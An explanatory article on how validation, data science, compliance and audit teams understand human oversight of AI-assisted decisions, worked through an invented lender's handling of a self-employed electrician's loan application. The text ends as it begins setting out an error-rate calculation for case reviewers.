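# Human oversight of AI decisions across validation, data science and compliance teams

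## Human oversight of an AI-assisted decision and the teams that share it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to monitor an AI system in use and to intervene when it creates risk. It matters most where the system helps to make a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, pay an insurance claim or invite an applicant to an interview. Such a decision is AI-assisted whether the system makes it outright, recommends it or only provides a score. Some of these systems require human oversight by law. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Organisations that use AI in this way usually promise human oversight too, but their teams often mean different things by the phrase.

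Several teams share the work, at different times and with different powers. Following a single decision from start to finish shows who they are.

### One application, from model to complaint

The example throughout is an invented consumer lender, with illustrative figures. It receives 10,000 loan applications a month. An AI model scores each one from the applicant's income, debts and payment history, and recommends approval or refusal. The system carries out its own recommendation on 8,800 applications without anyone at the lender reading the file. The other 1,200 go to case reviewers, employees who check individual recommendations and can change them. Sending a case to a reviewer is called a referral, and replacing the AI's recommendation is called an override.

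One of the 10,000 applications comes from a self-employed electrician who wants to buy a van. The data science team, who build, tune and monitor the model, began to shape the decision long before the electrician applied. They chose which past loans the model would learn from, which details of an applicant it would use and what counted as a bad loan. US bank regulators write in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that model development is "not purely a technical exercise", because the developer's judgement affects the design, the inputs and the assumptions. If most of the past loans went to salaried employees, the electrician's score is based on little relevant evidence, and people who read the application file later won't see that in it.

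A named manager, the model owner, is accountable for the model's use and results. At the lender, this is the manager who runs consumer lending. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, sets out the owner's duties in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027. The owner coordinates development, deployment and monitoring, and must state at the outset what the model is for and how staff will use its output. OSFI allows the owner to also be the model's developer or user, so the title alone does not show how independent the owner is of the work.

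Before the model goes live, the validation team tests it independently of the people who built it. Validators examine the design and its assumptions, compare the model's estimates with what borrowers actually did, and document where the model is unreliable. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators expect validation before first use in most cases. If an urgent business need forces an earlier start, they advise informing those involved of the model's limitations and considering limits on its use or closer monitoring. They also want "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get the model changed. At the lender, a validator might find the scores for self-employed applicants too erratic to act on alone and press for a rule that refers all of them for human review.

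Validators do not necessarily approve the models they examine. OSFI separates the "model reviewer", who examines a model, from the person or committee with authority to approve it, who typically decides after considering the reviewer's findings. A model reviewer is easy to confuse with a case reviewer, who examines applications and has usually never seen how the model works internally.

When the electrician applies, the model recommends refusal, and the validators' rule makes the system refer the case to a reviewer. The reviewer reads the bank statements, sees that the purchase of tools explains one bad quarter, and overrides the recommendation. Without the rule, the system would have sent the refusal without human review.

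In the following months the data science team tracks approvals, refusals, overrides and, more slowly, repayments across all 10,000 monthly applications. Among other things, they look for model drift, a change in data or conditions after launch that makes a model less reliable. They catch a different kind of failure than the reviewer does. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a 2025 research seminar where a working group on hiring distinguished individual risks from aggregate ones such as long-term discrimination. The distinction also applies to lending. A reviewer who reads one file at a time has little chance of noticing that the model refuses self-employed applicants too often. The data scientists can see that pattern, but their charts don't show the purchase of tools.

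Suppose instead that the system had refused the electrician automatically, and the electrician complained. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, counts this as a form of human oversight too. The June consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls it "contestability" and gives customers appealing against loan refusals as the example. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that the FSB released the finished version in October. The lender's compliance team interprets its legal duties, turns them into requirements and checks that the other teams meet them. For instance, it decides what staff must tell a refused customer and what a complaint handler must re-examine. A complaint may lead the lender to correct one decision. Several similar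 complaints are also evidence about the model, if somebody passes them on to the people who can change it.

According to the Federal Reserve, internal auditors evaluate whether the lender's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and whether staff carry out the policies, generally without repeating the development or validation work. An auditor at the lender would ask whether the validators' finding led to the referral rule and whether the rule is working, but would not retest the scores for self-employed applicants.

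### The three lines of defence

Banks commonly sort these teams into three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk, the second is the functions that challenge it, and the third is internal audit. At the lender, the model owner, the case reviewers and the data science team belong to the first line, and validation and compliance belong to the second.

The FSB outlines how the scheme can work for AI. First-line staff assess what a particular use of AI is meant to achieve, how risky it is and what controls it needs. Second-line staff monitor AI risks across the whole institution and may assess compliance, data quality or model performance themselves. Auditors then provide independent assurance in proportion to the stakes.

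The scheme is looser than an organisation chart suggests. *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (Institute of Internal Auditors [IIA], 2020), which revised it, dropped "defense" from the name and stressed that the lines denote roles, not departments. All the lines operate at the same time, and one team or person may hold both first-line and second-line roles. The business remains responsible for managing the risk it takes, even with a second line in place.

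When a lender promises that a human will be involved, customers probably picture the case reviewer, who works in the first line. Reviewers may be careful and fair, but they belong to the business whose lending they check, and that business may also want cases cleared quickly. Second-line staff challenge the first line's work but also take part in management's decisions, so the IIA regards them as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Only internal audit has that independence, because it answers to the board, and auditors lose it for any activity they have recently run themselves.

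Authorities differ in how much they emphasise formal separation of the second line. The FSB calls it essential that testing and risk management stay functionally separate from development. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators say the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on the reviewers' place in the organisation, though they warn about conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. Their guidance is non-binding and aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, but its principles cover a conventional scoring model like the lender's.

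### In, on and over the loop

The three lines classify people by their relation to the business. Another common set of terms classifies them by their relation to the decision itself, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual definitions. A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases. A human over the loop sets objectives and limits and reviews overall results. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) compares the human on the loop to a switch rather than a gate, because the system goes ahead by default instead of waiting for approval as it does with a human in the loop.

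The lender uses all three arrangements. Case reviewers are in the loop for the 1,200 referred applications, 12 per cent of the total in this illustration. The data scientists are on the loop for the other 8,800. The model owner is over the loop, and sets the score below which the system refuses an application, sets the largest loan it may grant unaided, and reviews the results every month.

Each arrangement has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates human approval of every case as the strongest but slowest control, and says it decays into rubber-stamping when volume rises. If the lender put a reviewer on every application, the review workload would grow from 1,200 cases to 10,000, and without many more staff, reviewers would have far less time for each. On-the-loop monitoring keeps the speed but relies on sustained vigilance, which people are poor at. Over-the-loop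 review copes with any volume, but the reviewers learn of harm to individuals late. The same work recommends combining the arrangements according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval kept for large sums or vulnerable people. The lender's design roughly does this, provided its referral rules select the right 1,200 cases.

Oversight "on the loop" is also weaker than it may sound. If the lender's system sends out refusals within seconds, no data scientist can stop the electrician's refusal before it goes out. The team can notice a pattern, have the system restricted and get past cases reopened. But because they supervise the decisions as a whole, a particular applicant benefits only if the problem shows up across many cases.

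The terms are not quite standard either. The FSB uses "human-in-the-loop" only where humans approve all the AI's decisions, and its "human-on-the-loop" includes people who step in when the AI's confidence is low. By those definitions, if low confidence triggers a referral, the whole lender is on the loop, including its reviewers. The FSB's closest equivalent to "over the loop" is "human-in-command", which means high-level control over the AI's degree of autonomy and its guardrails.

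### A working definition and its three layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The framework grew out of the 2025 seminar, which brought together computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers.

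"Deliberate" in this definition means that somebody has to assign people to oversight, train them and give them a place in the organisation. An employee who happens to be near the system is not enough. Intervention requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. A reviewer who can read the electrician's file but cannot change the outcome would lack that power.

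Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes the case when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person also spots wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones unchanged, so that human and AI together do better than either would alone. This last standard helps discourage unnecessary overrides, since a reviewer who changes a sound recommendation also causes harm.

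The framework separates the task from its oversight and divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers watch individual outputs and halt, change or override them before harm occurs. Systemic overseers look across many cases and retrain the model, redesign it or change how staff work with it. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual obligations. These are roles, so one person can hold several. A radiologist who uses an AI tool to read scans and corrects its mistakes is both doing the task and overseeing it. The lender's case reviewers also do both.

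In one hiring example, people in different roles oversee an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. The system's transcription is less accurate when the sound is poor, and even less so when English is also not the applicant's first language. A hiring manager judges whether each applicant's score is fit to use and can ignore it. A technician monitors whether scores shift between groups of applicants. Compliance officers assess whether the problems reported to them amount to unfairness. Even in this small arrangement, Gaube and colleagues found a risk of diffused responsibility between two designated overseers when they filled in their documentation template.

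The lender's teams fit the scheme as follows.

| Team | Work at the lender (illustrative) | Line | Oversight layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reviewers | Check 1,200 referred applications a month, one by one | First | Real-time |
| Data science team | Build the model and watch results across all 10,000 | First | Systemic |
| Model owner | Answers for the model's use and sets its limits | First | Systemic |
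| Validation team | Tests and challenges the model | Second | None of its own |
| Compliance team | Sets legal requirements and checks that teams meet them | Second | Compliance |
| Internal audit | Assesses whether the other teams' arrangements work | Third | None of its own |

The compliance row is an imperfect fit. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but their example is a hospital compliance officer who orders a model to be retrained in response to patient reports. The lender's compliance officers work in much the same way, reviewing complaints and samples of files after customers have received their answers.

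The absence of a validation layer matters more. It is missing partly because the definition concerns an AI system in use, while validators do much of their work before launch. Langer and colleagues report that one working group at the seminar drew a similar boundary, treating design, training and organisational conditions as enabling oversight but not as oversight themselves. But validation continues after launch. OSFI lists assessing monitoring results, as part of periodic or ongoing validation, among the examiner's possible duties, and that is oversight on any reading.

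This later work comes closest to fitting in the systemic layer, where Gaube and colleagues place developers and technicians, the people whose judgement validators are meant to question. The FSB goes further and would assign monitoring after deployment to staff who took no part in design or development. A lender that used only the three layers could therefore have its data scientists assessing their own model, with nobody assigned to challenge them. The framework calls for "at least" three layers, so the lender has both the room and good reason to add a fourth for validation.

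## Why the same phrase means different things to different teams

A promise of human oversight doesn't specify what people oversee, when they do it, what they can change, or what purpose the oversight serves. Each of the lender's teams can reasonably interpret the phrase based on its own daily work. Problems arise when one team relies on another team's promise but understands it differently.

### Four sources of ambiguity

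People can oversee a case, a model or a process. A case reviewer who reads the electrician's file oversees a case, and a data scientist who tracks approvals across 10,000 applications oversees a model. The process is wider than both and includes the referral rules, the reviewers' workload and the route complaints take. In *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) uses "oversight" only for the process. Drawing on control theory, the paper distinguishes control, which directly steers an activity, from oversight, which checks that the control works well. In a factory, for example, staff and rules control production, and a quality committee oversees it by monitoring and correcting the output.

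Even people who agree on what to oversee differ on when to do it. Validation comes mostly before launch and monitoring after it, while a case reviewer acts before a decision takes effect and a complaint handler afterwards. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for AI hiring systems, with a question on whether oversight takes place after each critical step or only at the end. If a recruiter sees only the final shortlist, nobody has looked at the applicants the system removed earlier.

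The power to intervene can be anything from a right to comment to a right to shut the system down. Salgado-Criado's list ranges from isolating a single case to overriding a decision to a complete shutdown. In a lending example, *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives several such powers to one person. A loan officer or risk manager makes the final decision on each loan, allows for circumstances such as a recent job change, and can pause the AI if they find systemic bias. The paper calls this "human-in-command", a term the FSB also uses. At the lender, nobody holds all of these powers. A case reviewer can override a refusal but cannot change the model's limits, while the model owner, who can change them, does not read the files.

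People also want oversight for different reasons, and work that serves one may do nothing for another. Accuracy requires someone to catch the AI's mistakes, while legality requires the organisation to meet its legal duties. Accountability requires a person who answers for the result, and dignity requires someone to consider the applicant as a person. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (ADM is automated decision-making), finds system performance, human agency and responsibility among the goals in the literature, and argues that it is hard to show that oversight achieves any of them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, take a similar set of goals (compliance, dignity and responsibility) from a debate about lethal AI systems and see the same problems in finance and healthcare.

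### A clerk who approves every output

Suppose the lender dropped its referral rules and instead required a clerk to press "approve" before any of the month's 10,000 decisions went out. At 20 seconds each, an illustrative figure like the others, the work would take about 56 hours a month, so one clerk could do it part-time. The lender could then truthfully announce that a human approves every decision.

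Under this arrangement, the clerk checks every case, whereas the lender's reviewers see only the 1,200 that are referred. But 20 seconds is only long enough to notice obvious errors, such as an impossible date of birth. The clerk couldn't read a bank statement in that time, so would miss the electrician's tool purchases. The arrangement is close to worthless as oversight of the model, because the clerk, like a case reviewer, sees one application at a time. It doesn't provide oversight of the process either, because the clerk is part of that process, and someone else has to detect whether the clerk has started approving applications without looking at them.

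The arrangement's main strength is its timing. Nothing reaches a customer until the clerk acts, so the clerk could in principle prevent a harm that the data scientists would discover weeks later. With only an "approve" button, though, the clerk can delay a wrong refusal but not correct it. Adding a "return for review" button would make the clerk's job a real check, if a hurried one.

The result also differs for each of the four purposes. The clerk improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce, which experiments suggest is harder than it sounds. Legality depends largely on which law applies. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* contrasts European data protection rules on decisions "based solely on automated processing" with the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight. The mere presence of a clerk may help the lender's case under the data protection rules, but it would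 not under the AI Act.

Putting a name on every decision seems to improve accountability at first, but the worker named may absorb blame in a way that protects the automated system. In a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Johann Laux recalled Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs an impact to protect the people inside. The clerk, who did not build the model and had 20 seconds, would be vulnerable to such blame.

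A refused applicant who hears that a person approved the decision will probably imagine someone weighing the application. The clerk didn't do that, and an applicant who learned this might feel treated with less dignity than one who was told a machine had decided.

### A required step without oversight

Baum and Laux discuss almost exactly this clerk in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. Their taxonomy sorts people by their causal role while the system is running. Human involvement is constitutive (a gate) if the process cannot produce a decision without it. It is corrective (a switch) if the process produces decisions by default and a person can prevent, change or override them.

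One can apply the distinction by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The clerk's role is constitutive because no decisions go out if the clerk goes home. The lender's data scientists have a corrective role, since the 8,800 automatic decisions go out even when they are away. The same question separates levels 5 and 6 on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if a human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority. Baum and Laux see a change of kind, because doing nothing blocks the action at level 5 and permits it at level 6.

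The paper then defines a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor operations consciously and intervene when necessary, in order to reduce the AI's risks substantially. It argues that overseeing a process means supervising it from outside the chain of events that produces the decision. A person in a constitutive role is part of that chain, so performing a required step, however often, does not amount to oversight. For example, a clerk who must approve every output and does so without judgement has a constitutive role but is not an overseer.

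The conclusion applies to roles, and one person can have two. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver has a constitutive role because they must choose the car's destination, and a corrective role because they can take over if the automated driving fails. Baum and Laux warn that combining the roles can lead to conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Where a separate overseer isn't feasible, they suggest adding an independent one at another level of the organisation, or showing the person where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

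This is awkward for the lender, because the 1,200 referred applications wait until a case reviewer decides, which makes the reviewers constitutive too. On this account, carefully reading the electrician's bank statements is part of making the decision. It counts as oversight only to the extent that the reviewer is prepared to watch for the model's failures and act on them. Salgado-Criado is stricter, and treats any design in which software handles routine cases and flags the rest for a person as part of the control system. The overseer would then have to be someone outside that system with authority to take control away. Gaube and colleagues, including Baum and Laux, more readily accept that someone can do a task and oversee it at once.

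Baum and Laux's definitions have the odd result that the person most likely to save the electrician from a wrong refusal is not, in that capacity, overseeing anything. They are a proposal, not a survey of how people talk, so an organisation can reasonably keep calling its reviewers overseers. It should still follow the taxonomy in asking separately whether a decision can go out without a given person and whether that person is equipped to catch a bad one. A decision can't go out without the clerk, but the clerk isn't equipped to catch a bad one, while a trained reviewer with enough time is.

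The taxonomy also divides corrective roles by time. In synchronous oversight, a person can intervene before an output takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, the person reviews past operations and changes future ones. In anticipatory oversight, the person sets limits in advance and revises them with experience. Synchronous oversight can include a delay, as it would if the lender held its automatic refusals overnight for a data scientist to inspect each morning. Currently, the data scientists' work is asynchronous, and the model owner's cap on automatic loans is anticipatory.

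A person in the right position may still lose the independence it requires. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and gradually learns to judge danger by the system's criteria, even when overriding it. The same could happen to a reviewer who has read model scores beside loan files for five years, although the lender's records would show no change in the reviewer's role.

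### Humanwashing and the management of liability

Some of the vagueness is convenient. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes an AI system look as good as possible by mentioning a human without disclosing the system's drawbacks. They mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop".

One account traces the phrase "in the loop" to remotely controlled machines. Sensors sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions back to motors, and a human operator could join the circuit. A lending decision has no such circuit, because its data come from many places and the result does not normally return to each of them. The everyday expression adds a second confusion. A colleague who is kept in the loop receives news and usually need not act on it, whereas a person in a control loop acts. A monthly report to the lender's model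 owner would be enough to put a human in the loop in the weaker, everyday sense, so a firm can supply that person with information and let customers imagine that the person has control.

Firms have reasons to claim that a human plays a role without explaining what the role is. Laux noted in the podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. Wilson and colleagues add that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, gave firms a legal incentive to make such claims by excluding systems in which a human played a role. They also cite Ben Green's argument that human oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

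*Humanwashing* is an argument about language. It does not measure how many firms mislead anyone, and its research agenda calls for surveys and workplace observation to find out what the people "in the loop" do. Its rule of thumb is that a human with no evident effect on decisions is probably there for show. That seems hasty, because many organisations have never measured their reviewers' effect, and those reviewers may be good. The rule still raises two useful questions about the lender's promise: what effect does the lender claim its reviewers have, and what evidence does it have for that claim?

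Goldenfein argues that legal regimes require human involvement in three different forms: as a final decision-maker, a system operator, or an input to a supply chain. Each form creates a different relationship between the overseer and the organisation that controls the automation, and this affects who is accountable. An oversight requirement then becomes what Goldenfein calls a "managerial instrument", which an organisation uses to balance compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability.

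The clerk example shows how this could happen without any deception. For 56 hours of wages a month, the lender would keep nearly all the speed of automation, gain an argument about compliance and have an employee's name beside every refusal. Balancing these objectives is an ordinary part of management, but a team that hears "we have human oversight" cannot tell which one the lender put first.

Goldenfein's argument relies on the claim that empirical studies consistently find no improvement in system performance from human oversight. Some of the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which human-AI combinations did worse overall than the better of the two alone, but showed gains where the humans had outperformed the AI. Improving accuracy is therefore a reasonable aim for oversight in some settings and a poor one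 in others, and a general promise of oversight leaves unclear which kind of setting applies.

### What practitioners mean by oversight

There is little direct evidence about people at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a field of mostly conceptual papers and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, where research on how people actually oversee AI has only begun. The existing studies of people at work are small, and none directly addresses the lender's question.

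Salgado-Criado came across the ambiguity by accident, early in the analysis of interviews with ten executives in Spain. Their interpretations of "oversight" ranged from active decision-making to monitoring and handling exceptions. The interviews took place between March and May 2023 and lasted about an hour each. The interviewees included three data science directors, three operations managers and two commercial managers, whose companies used AI systems to set hotel and airline prices, plan retail discounts and assess bank risks.

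The purposes of oversight also varied. A retail chain's algorithm maximised margins, so somebody had to change the model when store managers sometimes needed to clear excess stock. A hotel company adjusted an algorithm because the photographs it chose attracted bookings but did not suit the brand. Neither correction had much to do with safety or law, the purposes that dominate the regulatory debate. The interviewees were more united on accountability. All their systems had a human overseer, mainly because the company wanted someone to answer for the results.

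The interviewees gave the phrase a range of meanings, but their later answers are less independent because the researcher introduced control-theory vocabulary to give them a common language. Only the bankers reported being responsible for uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Salgado-Criado sees the low-risk cases as an advantage because compliance tends to crowd out other topics in high-risk settings, but they make the interviews less useful to a lender.

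Even when an organisation has assigned roles, the people with formal authority may not be the ones who decide. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) draws on two engineers' retrospective diaries about a customer-support chatbot they had helped to build, and on interviews with eight AI experts from universities and industry, each with at least three years' experience. One of the four themes identified in this material was that people negotiated who had the authority to decide, often beyond their formal roles, based on expertise, the task and their confidence in the system's output.

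The diaries also show that technical and operational views of a good answer differed. The chatbot's first version drew on the company's manuals, and its responses often didn't match how support staff solved problems in practice. The engineers rebuilt it around knowledge that people had written for the purpose, and gave support staff a tool for updating topics and logging unresolved questions. More generally, teams repeatedly faced a tension between automated metrics, which were easy to apply at scale, and human evaluation, which took so much time that they used it selectively.

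Suksakul and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they relied on people's own accounts. The diarists were describing their own project, and a support chatbot is quite different from a system for credit decisions. The experts included data scientists, AI engineers and product managers. Compliance staff appear in other people's recollections of negotiating requirements with them.

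In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Ten described siloed departments and gaps in communication, and ten saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility. Some departments did not want to take responsibility for AI compliance and felt that another department should ensure it. Technical staff emphasised risks and vulnerabilities in the system. Non-technical staff, such as those in marketing operations, saw accountability as a matter for outside providers or the compliance department.

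The same people wanted different things from human oversight. Eight wanted human checks at certain points, six wanted ongoing monitoring, and three of them wanted both. Thirteen thought that humans need to be able to understand the model's decisions. In Baum and Laux's terms, checks at certain points seem constitutive and monitoring seems corrective. This is an inference, since McCormack and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between definitions.

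The researchers recruited the 15 participants through their own professional networks. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cyber security and three in data analytics, and none were listed as validators or compliance officers. The finding that compliance teams often had little connection with operations therefore comes from people outside those teams, and compliance officers might have described operations as the disconnected side.

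*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, November 2026) reviews how organisations put responsible AI into practice in machine-learning systems. It gives the most explicit statement of the split between technical and business teams: technical teams may judge correctness by statistical performance across a population, while business stakeholders may focus on whether individual outcomes cross a decision threshold. At the lender, a model with a low overall error rate could satisfy the data scientists while a branch manager asks why the electrician fell just short of the cut-off.

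This contrast is plausible and fits what the chatbot engineers found, but Nirujan and colleagues hedge both halves and cite no study for it. It is their synthesis, not a reported finding of the 44 studies they reviewed. When two reviewers read the full texts to decide which studies to include, their agreement scored only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled the conflicts by discussion. The review also found that relatively few of the studies provide concrete mechanisms for assigning responsibility to people or building their decisions into daily operations.

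### Comparing the three teams

No published study seems to have asked validators, data scientists and compliance officers what they mean by human oversight. The closest sample is in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), which is about data quality. Its interviewees include a bank data scientist who develops and monitors models, another who validates them, and four legal and compliance staff in the audit industry. Two finance studies also have relevant samples, but both are about explaining AI decisions. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) draws on interviews at three major Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities, with technical experts and people in governing roles such as compliance officers and model owners. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 practitioners, two of whom combined another job with that of internal regulator.

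An older study found the same kind of disagreement over a related word, "interpretability". In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners, mostly data scientists or machine-learning engineers, from 20 companies. They distinguished people who build models, people who try to break them and people who use the results. What made a model interpretable depended partly on the person's role, and colleagues negotiated it with each other. This makes a similar pattern for oversight more likely but doesn't show that it exists.

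The comparison therefore has to start from the three teams' duties. *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* (2024) describes validators who rebuild a model's logic, repeat the developers' tests, examine how the developers treated the data, and run further tests. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes a second line in which a risk team and a legal and compliance team typically share the work. The table shows what each team at the lender would most naturally take "oversight" to mean, given its duties. The entries are inferences from those duties, not reports of what real employees said.

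| Team | Object | Timing | Power | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | The model's results across all cases | After decisions go out | Retrain or adjust the model, or ask for limits on its use | Accuracy |
| Validation | The model, its data and its assumptions | Before launch, after changes and at intervals | Press for changes, and in some firms withhold approval | Soundness for the stated use |
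| Compliance | The process and its records | When setting requirements, and later through samples and complaints | Set requirements and press for correction | Legality and accountability |

Firms differ even within a row. *Lessons From Model Risk Management* makes validators responsible for approving models, while OSFI separates approval from validation. According to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, a legal and compliance team belongs to the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance, and to the second if it only gives support and cannot make decisions. Two compliance officers with the same title could therefore give different accounts of what they have the power to stop.

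No one in the table has dignity as their main purpose. The people best placed to serve it are the case reviewer who reads the electrician's file and the staff member who answers the complaint, and neither belongs to the teams that would normally write the lender's definition of oversight.

### A broad term and a specific definition

There is a reasonable case for leaving the term broad. In the podcast, Ali Shah, who leads the consultancy Accenture's responsible AI practice, argued that no single blueprint suits every use, and said he would rather give organisations a library of patterns to adapt. Laux compared a doctor who checks a recommended treatment with somebody who decides whether to use a paragraph from ChatGPT. Both are humans in the loop, but their training and the stakes differ greatly. A definition precise enough for one would be wrong for the other, and technology that acts on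 its own recommendations would soon make both definitions out of date.

A broad term may also help teams cooperate. Validators, data scientists and compliance officers can all agree to human oversight and begin working together before they have settled what it involves. McCormack and colleagues found that some organisations had formed AI steering committees with members from several departments, and a shared aim, even an imprecise one, presumably makes such a committee easier to convene. Nobody has tested whether the imprecision itself helps. However, the requirements of Suksakul and colleagues' participants evolved as technical, product and compliance staff negotiated, which suggests that fixing a definition at the start would have been premature.

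These are good reasons to use a broad word in a law or a company-wide policy, but they are much weaker for a particular system that is about to refuse someone a loan. Laux described an employer that appoints an overseer, gives them two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, and records the instruction requirement as met. Under a vague enough definition, the employer has done what it promised.

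A specific definition gives people details they can dispute, which the phrase "subject to human oversight" does not. The recruitment checklist covers who is responsible, at which stages they act, how they interact with the system and whether they have the training to recognise its risks. The loan example in *AI and Human Oversight* specifies who decides and what that person may do. A critic can then object that a loan officer with a full day of files has no time to look for systemic bias.

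The two positions fit together if the organisation keeps the broad term in its policy and spells out what it means for each system. For part of the lender's work, the result might read: "Case reviewers check every referred application before the decision goes out and can replace the recommendation, in order to correct errors about unusual incomes." This covers object, timing, power and purpose. It clearly doesn't describe the 8,800 applications that no reviewer sees, so those need a different sentence.

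### Three answers to one question

Suppose the lender has not yet done this, and a director asks three of its teams, "Is this model overseen?" Their answers, invented for this example from the duties in the table, are all true of the same month.

The head of data science says yes. The team tracked approvals, refusals and overrides across all 10,000 applications and found no sign of model drift.

The validator says the model has not been independently reviewed since launch. Only the data scientists who built it have examined its performance since the validation team's tests, and the validator does not count their monitoring as independent.

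The compliance officer says that 1,200 of the 10,000 decisions had human oversight, because each of those files names a reviewer who could have changed the outcome. For the other 8,800, the officer can find no one who could have stepped in before the customer received the answer.

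## How a case reviewer checks a single recommendation

A reviewer's name on a file shows only that someone could have changed the outcome. Their chance of noticing a mistake depends on how they worked through the file and how well they can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.

### From the file to the recorded reason

In a careful review, the reviewer first sees the electrician's application, bank statements, payment history and the reason for the referral, which here is the rule about self-employed applicants. The reason is worth showing because it points to a known weakness in the model. The screen does not yet show the AI's recommendation.

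The reviewer then records a provisional judgement, in this case to approve, because a purchase of tools explains the bad quarter. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give as a reason for this order that someone who has already seen a high risk score tends to notice the evidence that fits it, an effect known as anchoring. Without the early record, nobody could later tell whether the reviewer agreed with the AI or simply gave in to it.

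The system now shows its recommendation to refuse, and the reviewer looks for the cause of the disagreement. The reviewer may have information the model didn't have, such as what the electrician bought, or may have overlooked something the model used, such as a missed payment two years ago. If neither is true, the reviewer and the model have weighed the same facts differently, and the reviewer should hesitate before overriding the model, because models are often better than people at weighing a fixed set of facts.

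The reviewer can approve the loan, refuse it or ask the electrician for another document. Whatever the decision, the reviewer records a reason that a colleague could check, such as "Tool purchase in March explains the low balance, and income recovered in April", rather than "Applicant seems reliable". The reviewer should give a reason even when following the recommendation, because a form that requires an explanation only for overrides makes agreement the easier choice.

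### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

The same procedure can be thorough in one office and a formality in another. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

One requirement is epistemic access, which means the overseer knows enough about the situation to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. The lender's reviewer needs the bank statements and the warning about self-employed applicants, but does not need to know how the model calculates a score.

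Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an action that others in the workplace ignore by default. If a manager at the lender routinely reversed overrides to meet a refusal target, the override button would be a pseudo-option.

A person has self-control if they can choose any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove it, as can a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. So an employer can deprive a conscientious reviewer of self-control just by designing the job badly.

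The overseer also needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risks and to give suitable weight to other people's interests. An extreme failure would be a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicts of roles are more ordinary. A human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates may be reluctant to correct unfairness if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper. A loan reviewer who gets a bonus for clearing files quickly has a similar conflict.

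On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. By that standard, the clerk who had 20 seconds and only an "approve" button was not morally responsible for a wrong refusal, even though their name was beside it.

The four conditions are a philosophical proposal, and words such as "sufficient" are deliberately vague so that they fit different settings. The conditions help an organisation find out why a review might fail. They don't show how many mistakes a reviewer corrects or adds, which requires some arithmetic.

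### The error rate after review

Suppose a share *e* of the AI's recommendations is wrong. The reviewer's detection rate, *d*, is the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes.

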